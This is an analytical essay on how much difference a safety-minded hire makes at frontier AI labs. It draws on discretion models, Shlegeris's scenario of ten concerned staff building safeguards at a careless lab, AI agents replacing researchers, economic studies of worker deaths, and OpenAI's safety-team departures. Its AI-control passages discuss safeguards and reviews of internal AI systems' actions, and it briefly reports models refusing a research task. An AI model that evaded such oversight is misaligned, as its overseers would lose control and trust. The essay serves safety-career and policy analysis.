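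Another commenter said the answer depended on whether a disaster at a lab would require only one safety measure to fail or all of them. The commenter compared the first case to the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, and the second to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, where a problem gets through only if every layer has a hole in its path.

Suppose a lab has five safety steps. Four of them work 90% of the time at a careful lab and 50% at a careless one. The fifth works 50% of the time at both labs, and a new hire would raise this to 90%. If all five steps have to work, the hire raises the chance of success by 26 percentage points at the careful lab and by 2.5 at the careless one. If any one working step is enough, the hire reduces the chance of disaster by 2.5 percentage points at the careless lab and by 0.004 at the careful one, where the other four steps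 would catch almost everything. Real labs probably combine both patterns, because a good test is useless if managers ignore the result, but when there are several independent tests, one can catch a problem that another misses.

Some people thought DeepMind's culture was too difficult to change and hoped to make Anthropic the one lab with adequate safety standards. Others replied that DeepMind had strengths people overlooked, such as its research on international coordination and its leader Demis Hassabis's support for a joint international AI project. Hassabis's support is a weaker argument now, because he gave up day-to-day control of the lab in August 2026. The dispute over culture matters less for researchers who publish, since other labs can use their results.

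Carlsmith took concentration seriously as a concern but accepted adding to it, because he thought his particular work would be more useful at Anthropic than elsewhere. He also felt worse about a world without Anthropic than about the current one. In a footnote, he cautioned that anyone making this comparison should try to imagine what all of Anthropic's current staff would be doing instead. Some might be building safety teams at OpenAI or DeepMind, and others might be making those companies' models more powerful.

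## Which jobs at a lab are hardest to fill with someone equivalent

Carlsmith's case for joining Anthropic depended on the job he was taking. Someone who helps design a model's character makes many choices that another person would make differently, while an engineer who keeps a database running makes few. A more skilled hire does better work than the runner-up in almost any job, but a hire who worries more about AI risk does better only where the job leaves room for judgement.

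### The discretion test

Three quantities determine how much a difference in values is worth.

- Discretion (d) is the share of the job's important results that the person in the post decides, rather than a manager, a customer or a technical requirement.
- The difference in use (g) is how much better the hire would make those decisions than the runner-up.
- Time (T) is the number of years the hire stays in the job and keeps the views they arrived with.

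If everything the job affects is worth V units a year, the difference in values between the hire and the runner-up adds V × d × g × T units. Suppose, with invented numbers, that V is 10 and the hire decides half of the results (d = 0.5), makes those decisions 40% better than the runner-up would (g = 0.4), and stays for four years (T = 4). The difference then adds 8 units. It adds only 0.8 if the hire decides a twentieth of the results, and nothing if the runner-up has the same views, however much freedom the job allows.

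T is easy to overestimate because people can change their minds without leaving. If a fraction s of staff stay each year, and a fraction v of those who stay keep their views, the hire spends an average of 1/(1 − sv) years in the job with their original concerns. SignalFire's estimate that 80% of Anthropic's employees stay for two years implies that about 89% stay each year. At that rate, the average is 9.5 years if nobody's views change, but only 5.1 if a tenth of those who stay lose their concern each year. This makes less difference to someone who expects the next three years to be decisive, because over that period it reduces the average only from 2.7 years to 2.5.

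Some of the people 80,000 Hours consulted about lab jobs warned that colleagues could change a newcomer's mind through social pressure rather than good arguments. A lab's staff tend to believe in its decisions, since people who don't are less likely to work there. Pay that rewards staying can also keep people in a job after they think they should leave. 80,000 Hours thought people were unlikely to reverse their views completely at companies that take the risks at least somewhat seriously, and it advised employees to keep friends and savings that don't depend on the company. Some changes of mind are improvements. The gap between the hire and the runner-up can also close if concerned colleagues would have persuaded the runner-up to share their concerns.

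### Comparing the jobs

Nobody has measured how much discretion lab employees have, so the ratings in this table are rough guesses based on what each job involves.

| Job | Room for judgement | How differently the runner-up would use it |
|---|---|---|
| Leading alignment research | Large | Moderately |
| Designing evaluations | Large | Moderately or greatly |
| Running established evaluations | Small | Slightly |
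| Writing a model's constitution | Large | Greatly |
| Policy | Medium | Greatly |
| Security | Medium | Slightly |
| General engineering | Small | Greatly, but on rare occasions |
| Capabilities research | Medium | Moderately, within limits the lab sets |

The runner-up for an alignment post probably also worries about AI, but may want to do different research from the person hired. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had experienced safety researchers score research proposals, then kept 92 pairs for which the researchers' preferences were especially clear. They estimated that even on these pairs, a human researcher would agree with the preferred choice only 77% of the time. If the hire and the runner-up each independently agreed with it at that rate, they would disagree with each other on about 35% of the pairs (2 × 0.77 × 0.23).

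A research lead decides what a whole team works on, so if the person hired and the runner-up would choose differently, the hire can redirect several people's work for a year. The runner-up's choice will sometimes be the better one. A junior researcher who joins an existing project has far less to decide.

Evaluations staff have the most discretion when they decide which dangers to test for, how hard to try to bring out a model's abilities, and how much evidence should count as a warning. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), the company confined its Astra model to more secure research environments in August 2026 because of preliminary evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. Someone had to judge that preliminary evidence was enough. A runner-up for the job from ordinary product testing might have waited for a firmer result, and a lab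 in a hurry would have had reason to let them. Once a test is routine, though, careful people will usually run it the same way.

Writing a model's constitution or specification is probably the hardest of these jobs to fill with someone equivalent. The document describes how the lab wants its model to behave, and the lab uses it in training. Its writers have to decide, for example, whether a model may ever deceive someone for their own good, and what it should do when its developer asks for something it considers wrong. Two people who write equally well could answer these questions differently, and their answers will influence how the model behaves with every user. Very few people do this work, so each has a lot of influence, but executives and colleagues review drafts, and training may not make the model behave as the text describes.

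In policy work, executives usually settle the company's position and staff decide how to express it. Someone who drafts a responsible scaling policy may choose how specific its commitments are, which affects whether anyone can later tell that the company broke them. These choices can also influence other companies. 80,000 Hours thinks Anthropic's 2023 policy influenced the ones OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted over the following year. The runner-up for a government affairs post may be a professional lobbyist with no particular concern about AI risk, so the two candidates' values can differ greatly. But 80,000 Hours also points out a conflict of interest, since these employees help a company shape the rules for itself and its competitors. A safety-minded person has little chance to act on their values if their job is to argue against a law they support.

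A security engineer who joins a lab from a bank wants to stop intruders just as much as one who joins because of AI risk. 80,000 Hours guesses that securing powerful systems is beneficial however responsible the company is, so the good the job does depends little on the holder's values. Those values may still affect priorities, such as whether the team protects model weights or customer data first. The company's willingness to spend may matter more. In an online discussion about safety staff, a former OpenAI employee said better security was the clearest thing they wished the company would do.

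General engineers mostly build what others have asked for. Their values matter on the few occasions when they notice something dangerous or are asked to do something they think is wrong. Most runners-up might say nothing in those cases. 80,000 Hours advises employees to spend almost all their working time doing the job well, because colleagues take criticism more seriously from a high performer. It adds that arguing badly for caution can make it look unconvincing, and that changing a lab's culture should be a bonus rather than a main reason for joining. An engineer's discretion may therefore be close to zero in the first year and grow with their reputation, provided they still hold the same views by then.

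Capabilities researchers can have a lot of freedom over methods but little over the purpose of their work. Their choice of project does matter, because according to 80,000 Hours, training larger models probably speeds up progress the most, and adapting a finished model for particular uses does so less. But a lab is unlikely to let a researcher keep choosing the less useful project. If the work is harmful, a well-intentioned hire therefore has few chances to make up for it.

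One adviser to 80,000 Hours thought an additional researcher would do little harm. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021, so one more researcher would add about one part in 6,000. That estimate is probably too low for a frontier lab, where a researcher has much more computing power than the average conference author. Even if it were right, one part in 6,000 of a very large harm could outweigh most of the good a person does in an ordinary career.

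### Ten concerned people in a careless company

The ratings also depend on the company. Buck Shlegeris's *Ten people on the inside* (2025) imagines a lab that occasionally talks about AI risk but, apart from ten employees, doesn't take misalignment very seriously. Misalignment is the danger that a model will pursue goals its developers never intended. Shlegeris, who works at Redwood Research, thought it fairly likely that at least some leading companies would be in this position if powerful AI arrived soon. He worried that researchers were planning too much for responsible companies with a comfortable lead.

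The ten could collect evidence of danger to persuade others, do alignment research, or put safeguards in place. Shlegeris concentrated on safeguards. He imagined a company that lets people do most things they take the initiative to do, but where the ten have little political influence. They can continue only as long as leaving them alone is easier than firing them. Their safeguards therefore have to use few resources. They also have to make almost no extra work for anyone else, because the company would reverse any that did. The ten can do complicated work themselves, as long as what other teams see is simple.

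Shlegeris concluded that ten such people were "much better than zero" and could substantially reduce the risk from the company if they were thoughtful. He wanted every major developer to have at least a few. Many more concerned people would work outside the company and could design methods for the ten to use. If the careless company was clearly ahead, he thought more responsible rivals should perhaps prioritize research it could adopt over reducing the risks from their own models. If it was one of several equals, he thought the ten should focus on preventing a disaster there and leave research that benefits everyone to other labs.

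Readers objected to almost every part of this. A commenter named Rohin said that almost every useful safeguard makes someone's work harder, because production systems are complicated and even asking a colleague for information takes up their time. Another commenter agreed, adding that engineers who have just got something working don't want anyone to touch it without a good reason. Rohin later made an exception for reviewing what AI systems inside the company had done after the fact, which would slow some people down but probably not by much. Someone replied that he was generalising from Google, whose systems are unusually complex. Another commenter suggested looking for safeguards that also improve the product, since the company would have its own reasons to keep them.

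The exception matters because it leaves the ten at least one useful thing to do. Rohin's objection seems right about safeguards that every team has to follow, but it is weaker against work a small team can do by itself, which is the kind Shlegeris had in mind.

A second dispute was about who the ten would be. A commenter named Zac thought Shlegeris far overestimated the influence and resources of safety staff at such a company. Rohin agreed that a very well-chosen group might achieve something but thought ten randomly selected safety researchers probably wouldn't accomplish much. Someone conceded in reply that some of the ten would need determination and political skill that are unusual among people who work on AI safety. A candidate should therefore compare more than research ability with the runner-up's, because in a company like this an average researcher who is good at getting colleagues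 to agree may be harder to replace than a stronger researcher who isn't.

They also disagreed about how much computing power the team would get. With equal shares, ten of 1,000 researchers would get 1%. Shlegeris imagined 3%, because a commenter had argued that many of the team's requests would seem reasonable to the company for other reasons. Rohin estimated 0.3%, because the team would not need much computing power and the company would value its work less than other researchers' work.

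But Rohin didn't think much depended on this, because a team can do useful safety work with 0.3%. Recent spending supports his view. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and 0.3% of that would be about $30 million, or $3 million for each of ten people. That is more than 60 times what the company gives each of its safety fellows over three months. A careless company could have a smaller budget or be less generous, but a lack of cooperation would probably limit the ten before a lack of computing power did.

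### Why one more person adds less at Anthropic

Shlegeris said his argument did not apply to Anthropic, because many people there would already try to put reasonable safeguards in place and one more would add far less. He thought joining could still make sense, especially to do research that other companies could use. By contrast, he usually advised people against leaving a company with very few safety staff, though this depended on their skills.

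The reason is that a company needs to adopt each safeguard only once. Suppose each safety researcher has a probability p of being someone who could get a particular safeguard adopted, and one such person is enough. If the company already has n safety researchers, the next one raises the chance of adoption by:

p × (1 − p)^n

The new person makes a difference only if they succeed and none of the others would have. The table uses p = 10% and adds a second case, in which the safeguard needs two people who can get it adopted.

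| Safety researcher added | Gain if one is enough | Gain if two are needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 10 percentage points | 0 |
| 2nd | 9 | 1 |
| 11th | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| 41st | 0.15 | 0.66 |

A group of ten has a 65% chance of including at least one such person, but only a 26% chance of including at least two. Zac and Rohin's doubts about a random ten make most sense if a safeguard needs several capable supporters. If it does, the first person to join a careless company may achieve nothing until others arrive, so it would help to know whether anyone else plans to join. Anthropic already had about 40 people doing technical safety research in September 2025, and a 41st adds little whether a safeguard needs one supporter or several.

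Accounting for the runner-up widens the gap between the companies. Suppose both would fill the post anyway, and the runner-up has a 10% chance of being equally concerned at the careless company and an 80% chance at Anthropic. If one capable person is enough, the first concerned hire at the careless company adds 0.9 × 10 = 9 percentage points, and the 41st at Anthropic adds 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03, a 300-fold difference. If the careless company were so obstructive that p fell to 1%, the first hire there would still add 30 times as much. These numbers are invented, but they could change considerably and the first hire at the careless company would still add more.

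The calculation assumes that the 40 researchers act independently. If they share a blind spot, they may all overlook the same safeguard, and a newcomer who thinks differently could add as much as the first person did. The calculation also doesn't apply to every kind of work. A research team still has other questions to work on after it answers one, so the value of adding a researcher probably falls much more slowly than the value of adding another person who would push for the same safeguard. This supports Shlegeris's exception for research that other companies can use.

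### When the substitute is an AI agent

A lab that can't hire its first choice may also give more of the work to AI agents, models that carry out tasks with little supervision. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimated how often agents completed, without help, the tasks that the company's researchers gave them. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and October, and the rate on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%. The researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, so better agents may explain only part of the rise.

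Doubling the agent's success rate can more than double the time saved. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, checking the agent's work takes half an hour, and the researcher does the whole task if the agent fails. If the agent succeeds 23% of the time, the researcher spends an average of 2.8 hours and saves 6% of their time. At 46%, they spend 2.1 hours and save 29%. Each result still takes half an hour to check, which limits the savings and makes judging whether results are right a larger part of the job.

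Parts of general engineering are becoming easier to replace. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model for its users. In September, OpenAI described declining attendance at sessions where engineers helped researchers fix failing experiments, and one team had stopped holding them. An engineer who mainly troubleshoots other people's experiments therefore has more reason to worry than one who writes the software that serves models to users.

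*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested experiment design, which once seemed a safer skill. It gave AI models and 24 human experts the same eight research problems, including making a model resist hostile prompts. Each participant proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote and ran all the code, so programming ability couldn't affect the comparison much. Everyone had up to 40 hours on one powerful chip.

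The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each problem, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final results, regardless of how much computing power they used, had doubled only about every 15 months.

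The models were still worse at judging whether a result was real or due to chance. The strongest human participants first measured how much scores varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. This is a serious weakness in evaluations, where a lucky result could make a dangerous model look safe. Models also did about half as well when Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method, although with only four problems the drop could have been chance. Safety research rarely comes with a scoring method, so the headline result probably overstates how easily a model could replace an alignment researcher.

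Jaffe and Sherburn classified experiments by models and final submissions by human experts, and found no wholly new methods in either group. On these problems, at least, human researchers had no advantage in originality that a lab would lose by replacing them with models.

*TasteVal* did not test the choice of which problem to work on, and the evidence on this is mixed. In Baig and colleagues' comparison of safety proposals, Claude Fable 5 agreed with the preferred choice 60% of the time, compared with 77% for people and 50% for chance. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so the model may have done little better than chance. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 research proposals by AI agents with papers from people working in the same fields. The agents fell well short, more in turning a direction into a specific approach than in finding directions people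 were pursuing. This kind of test scores agents on how closely they resemble human researchers, so it could give a low score to a proposal that was better than anything people had thought of.

OpenAI's researchers also complained about the agents' judgement. In interviews for the November report, they said the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra had come from people, but that agents had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that their own advantage in ideas would last. The research tasks that models can't do today are therefore a poor guide for a researcher who expects to stay for four years.

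### What agents do to the value of a hire

AI agents make a hire more replaceable only if the lab would use more of them because the hire declined the job. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. If a post stays empty, colleagues can use the computing power that the hire would have used, so the lab may recover some of the missing work.

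The earlier formula needs one more term to allow for this. If h is the headcount effect, r is the runner-up's relative output, and a is the share of the hire's output that extra agents would supply if the post stayed empty, the hire adds:

1 − r(1 − h) − ha

With h at 0.7 and r at 0.9, the hire adds 73% of their output if agents can't make up for any of it. If they can make up for 30%, the hire adds 52%.

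OpenAI also asked 101 people how much of their team they would give up for three months of access to the most capable agents. The median answer was 40%. This suggests that agents are very valuable, but the question compared having access with not having it, so the answer is weak evidence that a team that already has these agents could replace one more colleague with a few more of them.

Good agents can also make it matter more who is hired. Suppose a researcher's output is their speed multiplied by the quality of their judgement, and the hire is 20% better than the runner-up at both. The runner-up produces 1 unit and the hire 1.44. Now suppose agents let either person get 5 units of work done, so only judgement differs. The runner-up produces 5 units and the hire 6. The gap has fallen from 31% of the hire's output to 17%, but it has more than doubled in size, from 0.44 units to 1. If a shortage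 of computing power kept the agents from doing that much extra work, the gap in units could shrink instead.

This favours jobs with a lot of discretion over jobs that mainly require speed. It also gives candidates a reason to ask who chooses the agents' tasks, because an employee who only passes on instructions and checks the output may have less discretion than their predecessor.

### Who decides and who can object

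People at OpenAI still set research priorities and decide whether to enlarge, pause or release a system, according to its September report. High-level planning made up only a tiny share of what agents wrote, but that reflects what researchers asked for and doesn't show that models would plan badly. People keep these decisions partly because the company has given them the authority, and it could give some of it to models. If it did so without much scrutiny, a safety-minded manager could lose influence even though no model had matched their judgement.

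An employee who objects to a lab's decision can persuade colleagues, report the problem to a regulator or refuse to take part. An AI agent can do the employee's work without providing this check on the company, and a runner-up who would stay silent wouldn't provide it either. Models do sometimes refuse tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, for example, refused to work on one of the eight problems in Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal*. But a lab has more control over a model than over an employee, because it can rephrase the request, use another model or change the training.

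A successful objection may still achieve less than it appears to. In the week after OpenAI restricted Astra in August 2026, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on that class of model fell by 59%. About 85% of the freed computing power went to other models, so the total barely changed. The restrictions could still have made work on the most dangerous model safer. But if someone blocks a project to slow the whole lab down, much of the project's computing power will probably go to another project.

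Automation could also reduce the number of people whose objections matter. A commenter on Shlegeris's post suggested that a company might eventually do its most important work with a tiny, trusted group and many AI systems. Everyone outside the group would lose most of their discretion, and each person inside it would be extremely hard to replace. The commenter also thought that if people who worry about misalignment kept causing trouble, a company might learn to avoid hiring them, which would make them unlikely to be chosen for that group.

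## What happens when particular people leave

Many of the earlier examples use invented numbers because nobody can observe what would have happened if a hire had turned the job down. The closest observable case is a workplace that loses an employee. Some economists have studied deaths rather than resignations, because people often resign when their team is losing money or influence, and those troubles also affect what happens next. When an apparently healthy worker dies, the timing usually has little to do with how the employer was doing, so a similar employer that lost nobody gives a reasonable idea of what would have happened without the death.

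### Sudden deaths in small German firms

*How Substitutable Are Workers?* (Jäger, Heining and Lazarus, 2024) uses German social security records to study 33,983 worker deaths at firms with 3 to 30 full-time employees. The researchers included only full-time workers under 65 who had not had a hospital stay or a long sick leave in the previous five years. They matched each one with a living worker of the same age, sex and level of education, and with similar pay, at another firm, then followed both firms. The two groups of firms had followed the same trends before the deaths.

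About six months after a worker's death, firms employed an average of 0.34 fewer people than they otherwise would have. Some of the comparison workers had also left their jobs by then, so the death accounted for a loss of 0.87 of a worker, and the firm had replaced about 60% of that loss. A year later the shortfall was 0.12 of a worker, and after that it was too small to distinguish from zero. In the terms used earlier, the headcount effect was about 0.4 at first (0.34 ÷ 0.87) and close to 0 within three years.

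Filling the gap was expensive, though. The remaining full-time workers' pay rose by about 0.7% in the first year, and they became slightly more likely to stay. If a newcomer could have done the job just as well from the first day, the firm would have had no reason to pay its other workers more. From these changes, Jäger and colleagues estimated that replacing a worker cost between 65% and 278% of that worker's annual pay. Surveys of employers' spending on hiring and training usually give about one month's pay. Jäger and colleagues' estimate depends heavily on their model, and the low end comes from a version that treats some of the extra pay as payment for longer hours.

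The evidence on specialised workers is suggestive but weak. Colleagues in the same occupation gained €187 in the first year where that occupation was rare in the local labour market, and €122 where it was common, but the difference could easily be due to chance. When a manager died, the pay of people in other occupations fell, perhaps because their work had depended on the manager's. High local unemployment didn't seem to make replacement easier, possibly because the firm then had more unsuitable applicants to sort through. AI safety employers describe a similar problem when they complain that they reject hundreds of people and still can't fill senior posts.

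The typical worker in this study was a 46-year-old man with an apprenticeship and nine years at the firm, so the cost estimates don't transfer directly to alignment researchers. The headcount result is more useful, since even a firm of 14 people, with essentially no recruiting department, usually returned to its old size.

### Scientists and inventors who lost a collaborator

A firm can return to its old size without recovering what the person who left contributed to other people's work. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) tests for this loss using the sudden deaths of 112 eminent life scientists who were still active. It compares 5,267 of the scientists' coauthors at American medical schools with similar researchers whose eminent coauthor had not died. After the death, the coauthors' output fell by 5% to 8%, counting papers in widely cited journals more heavily,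 and did not recover.

Each star had an average of 47 of these coauthors. A 5% to 8% fall across all of them equals the output of 2.4 to 3.8 average coauthors, not counting what the star would have written without them. They would have written some of the missing papers with the star, but their other work declined too.

Coauthors who worked on similar topics to the star's lost the most, which suggests that they lost a source of ideas rather than a powerful friend. Those whose star had ties to the committees that award research grants did no worse than the rest. Most coauthors had not published with the star for years, so a vacancy in a current project can't explain much of the decline. The decline also took three or four years to become clear, about the length of a typical grant.

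Few safety hires are stars, so a study of ordinary inventors may be a better guide. Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, used American tax and patent records to identify 4,714 inventors who died at 60 or younger. They matched each to a living inventor born in the same year with the same number of patent applications, and compared the two groups' co-inventors. Eight years after a death, the surviving co-inventors earned 4% less than they otherwise would have and produced 15% fewer patents, weighted by citations.

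Inventors at the same firm who had never shared a patent with the person who died were not worse off, and even filed slightly more patents, perhaps because a promotion or a budget had become available. Co-inventors filed about 9% fewer patents on average in the years after a death, but only about 3% fewer when Jaravel and colleagues left out patents shared with the deceased, so most of the loss was joint work that never happened. The loss was larger after long or recent collaborations, which suggests that partners become more valuable to each other through experience rather than because they were an unusually good match from the start.

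In that last result, the hardest thing to replace about an inventor was what they had built up with particular colleagues over several projects. Someone with a job offer and the runner-up for the job would both start without it.

Whole fields seem to recover better than collaborators do. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin counted papers in the narrow fields where 452 eminent life scientists were working when they died. The scientists' former collaborators then published about 21% fewer papers in those fields, while other researchers published 8.6% more. Within five years, these additional papers had made up for the whole decline. They were unusually likely to be highly cited, drew on more recent research, and mostly did not build on the dead scientist's work.

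The fields therefore kept their output but changed direction, and outside scientists appear to have been reluctant to challenge the star. A dominant research lead at a lab could similarly hold back approaches that a successor would try. But we should expect less of this recovery inside a company, because people can join a lab's safety team only if the lab hires them, while anyone can submit a paper to a journal. Recovery is especially unlikely if the company is glad to see the work end.

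### Leaving a job and never taking it

These studies probably overstate what a lab loses when a candidate declines an offer, because an employee who leaves after years there takes away working relationships and knowledge of the lab's systems that a candidate doesn't have yet. The lab also doesn't choose when an employee leaves, whereas it usually has other applicants to consider when a candidate declines.

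Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trained researcher does 10 units of good a year and a new one does 6 in the first year and 10 a year after that. If a trained researcher leaves and the lab takes six months to replace them, it loses 5 units while the post is empty and another 4 while the newcomer learns, or 9 in total. If a candidate declines and an equally good runner-up starts a month later, the same work happens a month late, and the lab loses about 0.8 units. The two losses are closer if there is no acceptable runner-up, since the lab has an empty post either way.

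A researcher who leaves a lab usually continues their work somewhere else, whereas a death ends it. The loss to AI safety when a researcher leaves can therefore be much smaller than the loss to the lab. It can also be larger, if the researcher had influence over the company's decisions that they could not have from outside.

### The end of OpenAI's Superalignment team

No economist has found a set of sudden, unrelated departures from frontier labs, so the evidence about what happens when people leave these labs comes from individual cases. OpenAI has had more publicly reported departures than any other lab. In 2023 it set up the Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. The team's leaders, Jan Leike and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever,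 left in May 2024. OpenAI dissolved the team and passed its work to other research groups.

Leike joined Anthropic, and Sutskever started a company called Safe Superintelligence. John Schulman, another co-founder, was leading OpenAI's alignment work when he left for Anthropic that August. These departures were part of the exodus Goldman reported. The staff counts described earlier define safety work too differently to show how far OpenAI has rebuilt since.

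The team may have ended because its leaders left, or they may have left partly because it was already in decline. The order of events fits both explanations. When Leike left, he said publicly that his team had been struggling to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to products. Critics later accused OpenAI of withdrawing the fifth of its computing power that it had promised the team. If the company had already decided to give this work less, an equally able successor would have faced the same shortage.

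### Mission Alignment and the posts OpenAI refilled

In September 2024 OpenAI created a Mission Alignment team under Joshua Achiam, and in February 2026 it closed that team too. Data Phoenix describes the team's task as explaining the company's mission to staff and the public, and checking that internal operations were consistent with that mission. Gizmodo suggested that the team was Superalignment's successor, but the two teams did different jobs, so the closure did not end a second attempt at the same research.

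The mission alignment team was also small, with seven employees. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that OpenAI moved all of them to other teams and made Achiam its "chief futurist". The company called the change routine and said the others would do similar work elsewhere, but it did not specify where, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Disbands Mission Alignment Team, Elevates Josh Achiam to Chief Futurist*. People who keep doing similar work on separate teams may get as much done as before, but nobody then has the job of noticing when the company as a whole departs from its mission.

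Achiam left in July 2026, and so did Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems. The table shows how OpenAI handled these and earlier changes.

| Team or post | What changed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Both leaders left in May 2024 | Closed the team and gave its work to other groups |
| Head of safety systems | Lilian Weng left in 2024 | Gave the post to Heidecke, who had joined in 2021 |
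| Mission Alignment | Achiam became chief futurist in February 2026 | Closed the team and moved its staff |
| Chief futurist | Achiam left in July 2026 | Named no replacement at the time |
| Head of safety systems | Heidecke left in July 2026 | Made Saachi Jain interim head and searched for a permanent one |

OpenAI refilled the post that ran model testing from inside the company, since someone has to test each model before release. The post of chief futurist, which the company had apparently created for Achiam, had no obvious successor. A candidate can use the same distinction to judge a job offer. A lab that wrote the job description before meeting the candidate will probably hire someone else if they decline, but a job that a manager designed around one person may disappear, which implies a headcount effect close to 1.

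A safety post may lose authority even if it is refilled. The Next Web reports that when Heidecke left, OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, in the new position of vice president of research and safety. This was the second time in less than two years that the company had put its safety organisation under someone who led research. Glaese may find it easier than Heidecke did to get researchers to adopt safety measures, since they also report to her. But she now has to weigh safety delays against the research schedule herself, whereas a separate head of safety could take that conflict to someone more senior.

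### Disagreement over why safety staff leave

A departure is evidence about the value of a lab job only if we know why the person left. In an online argument, a commenter named Zac doubted that ten concerned employees could achieve much. He said only one or two safety people had quit a leading lab to protest against its safety policies, and he thought none of them had seen staying as a realistic option. Someone replied that about six people had publicly criticised OpenAI's attitude to risk as they left. Zac answered that at least two of the six had given other reasons for leaving.

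A former OpenAI employee then wrote that distrust of the company's leaders had been a significant reason for leaving, but bad safety policies had not. They also found it hard to know which policies a lab should adopt at this stage, and thought that many of the policies safety people had pushed for, including some that this person had proposed, were mostly for show. Part of the disagreement is therefore about whether leaving out of distrust of the leadership counts as leaving "over safety".

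The effect of a departure depends largely on whether the job was still useful when the person left. If a safety researcher quits because managers ignore everything the team recommends, a replacement will probably be ignored too, so the departure does little harm. If they quit a useful job in protest, the lab loses their work, and the protest has to achieve enough to make up for that loss. Others leave for work that looks more valuable, as Benton did when he moved from Anthropic to METR, which doesn't necessarily mean the lab job was worthless.

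People's stated reasons are not very reliable either. Someone who leaves may want to stay on good terms with former colleagues, or may own shares in the company. According to AInauten's *OpenAI’s Chief Futurist Is Leaving the Company* (2026), a summary of Wired's reporting, Achiam told staff that no particular incident had prompted his departure and that he planned to work on safe AI outside the major labs. His account is compatible with several of the explanations above.

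Some of the 2026 departures may have had little to do with safety. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) describes a wave of exits that also included the company's chief revenue officer and former chief operating officer. An unnamed source called the departures an overdue removal of underperforming leaders. Yet the head of ethics and a former leader of safety teams, Sandhini Agarwal, also left that summer, while the teams aligning OpenAI's most powerful models were going through a messy reorganisation. When so many people leave at once for different reasons, we can't attribute what happens next to any one of them.

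### When employees changed a decision

In at least one well-documented case, a safety-minded employee did something that others in the same position had not. OpenAI used to ask departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance, refused when he left in 2024. After journalists reported on the agreements that May, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's shares and released former employees from the promise.

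Kokotajlo's case is unusual because we can see roughly what a runner-up for his job would have done. Other departing staff had faced the same choice, and many had signed the non-disparagement agreement. His counterfactual impact was therefore probably large, though he shares the credit with the journalists and the other former staff who spoke to them. That impact came from the way he left, so an equally good but less stubborn researcher in the same job would not have had it.

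Employees had forced a much bigger reversal six months earlier. OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and he returned within days, after more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to resign. OpenAI could have replaced almost any one of them, but not all of them at once. A single signature made hardly any difference, so an individual's influence in such a case depends on how many colleagues they persuade to join them. The staff also overruled a board whose job was to hold the chief executive to the company's mission, so the outcome was not a victory for caution.

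Neither decision was about how to train or release a model. Disputes about training and release usually stay inside the company, so the public record probably omits some cases where staff succeeded and many more where they failed.

### Comparing labs with many and few safety staff

If safety-minded employees make a large difference, labs that have more of them should behave more carefully. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) offers a rough way to check. Seven outside experts graded nine AI companies on 37 indicators, such as how they test for dangerous abilities and whether they protect whistleblowers. The table lists four labs' scores alongside the staff counts from earlier. A score of 4.0 is an A. The last column is the grade for existential safety, which covers preparation for AI that could escape human control.

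| Lab | Safety staff | Overall score | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About 40 technical researchers (2025) | 2.66 (C+) | D+ |
| OpenAI | About 15 technical researchers (2025) | 2.28 (C) | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | About 30 technical researchers (2025) | 2.01 (C) | D |
| xAI | Two or three in any safety role (2026) | 0.65 (F) | F |

The lab with the most technical safety researchers has the highest score, and the one with almost no safety staff has by far the lowest. Of the other two, OpenAI scored higher than DeepMind despite having half as many researchers. Four companies are far too few to establish a pattern, and even a perfect match between staffing and scores would be weak evidence that the staff caused the difference.

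The main problem is selection. Safety-minded people prefer to work for companies that already take the risks seriously, and those companies are more willing to hire them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab with careful leaders would score 2.5 and one with careless leaders 0.7, whoever worked there. If the careful lab attracts 100 safety researchers and the careless one attracts three, staff numbers and scores will correlate perfectly even though the researchers affect neither score.

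Selection could also hide a real effect. If people chose labs where they thought they were most needed, as Shlegeris hoped at least a few would, the worst companies would have more safety staff than otherwise, and those staff might look useless or even harmful.

The grades also partly measure the staff. The experts rewarded published research and detailed safety frameworks, which are largely the work of safety teams, and they marked xAI down for showing no evidence of a meaningful safety team. Some of the gap may come from differences in disclosure, because xAI was one of four companies that did not answer the institute's survey. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several of the panel's members are prominent critics of the industry. They may be right about the risks, but less worried experts might have weighed the indicators differently.

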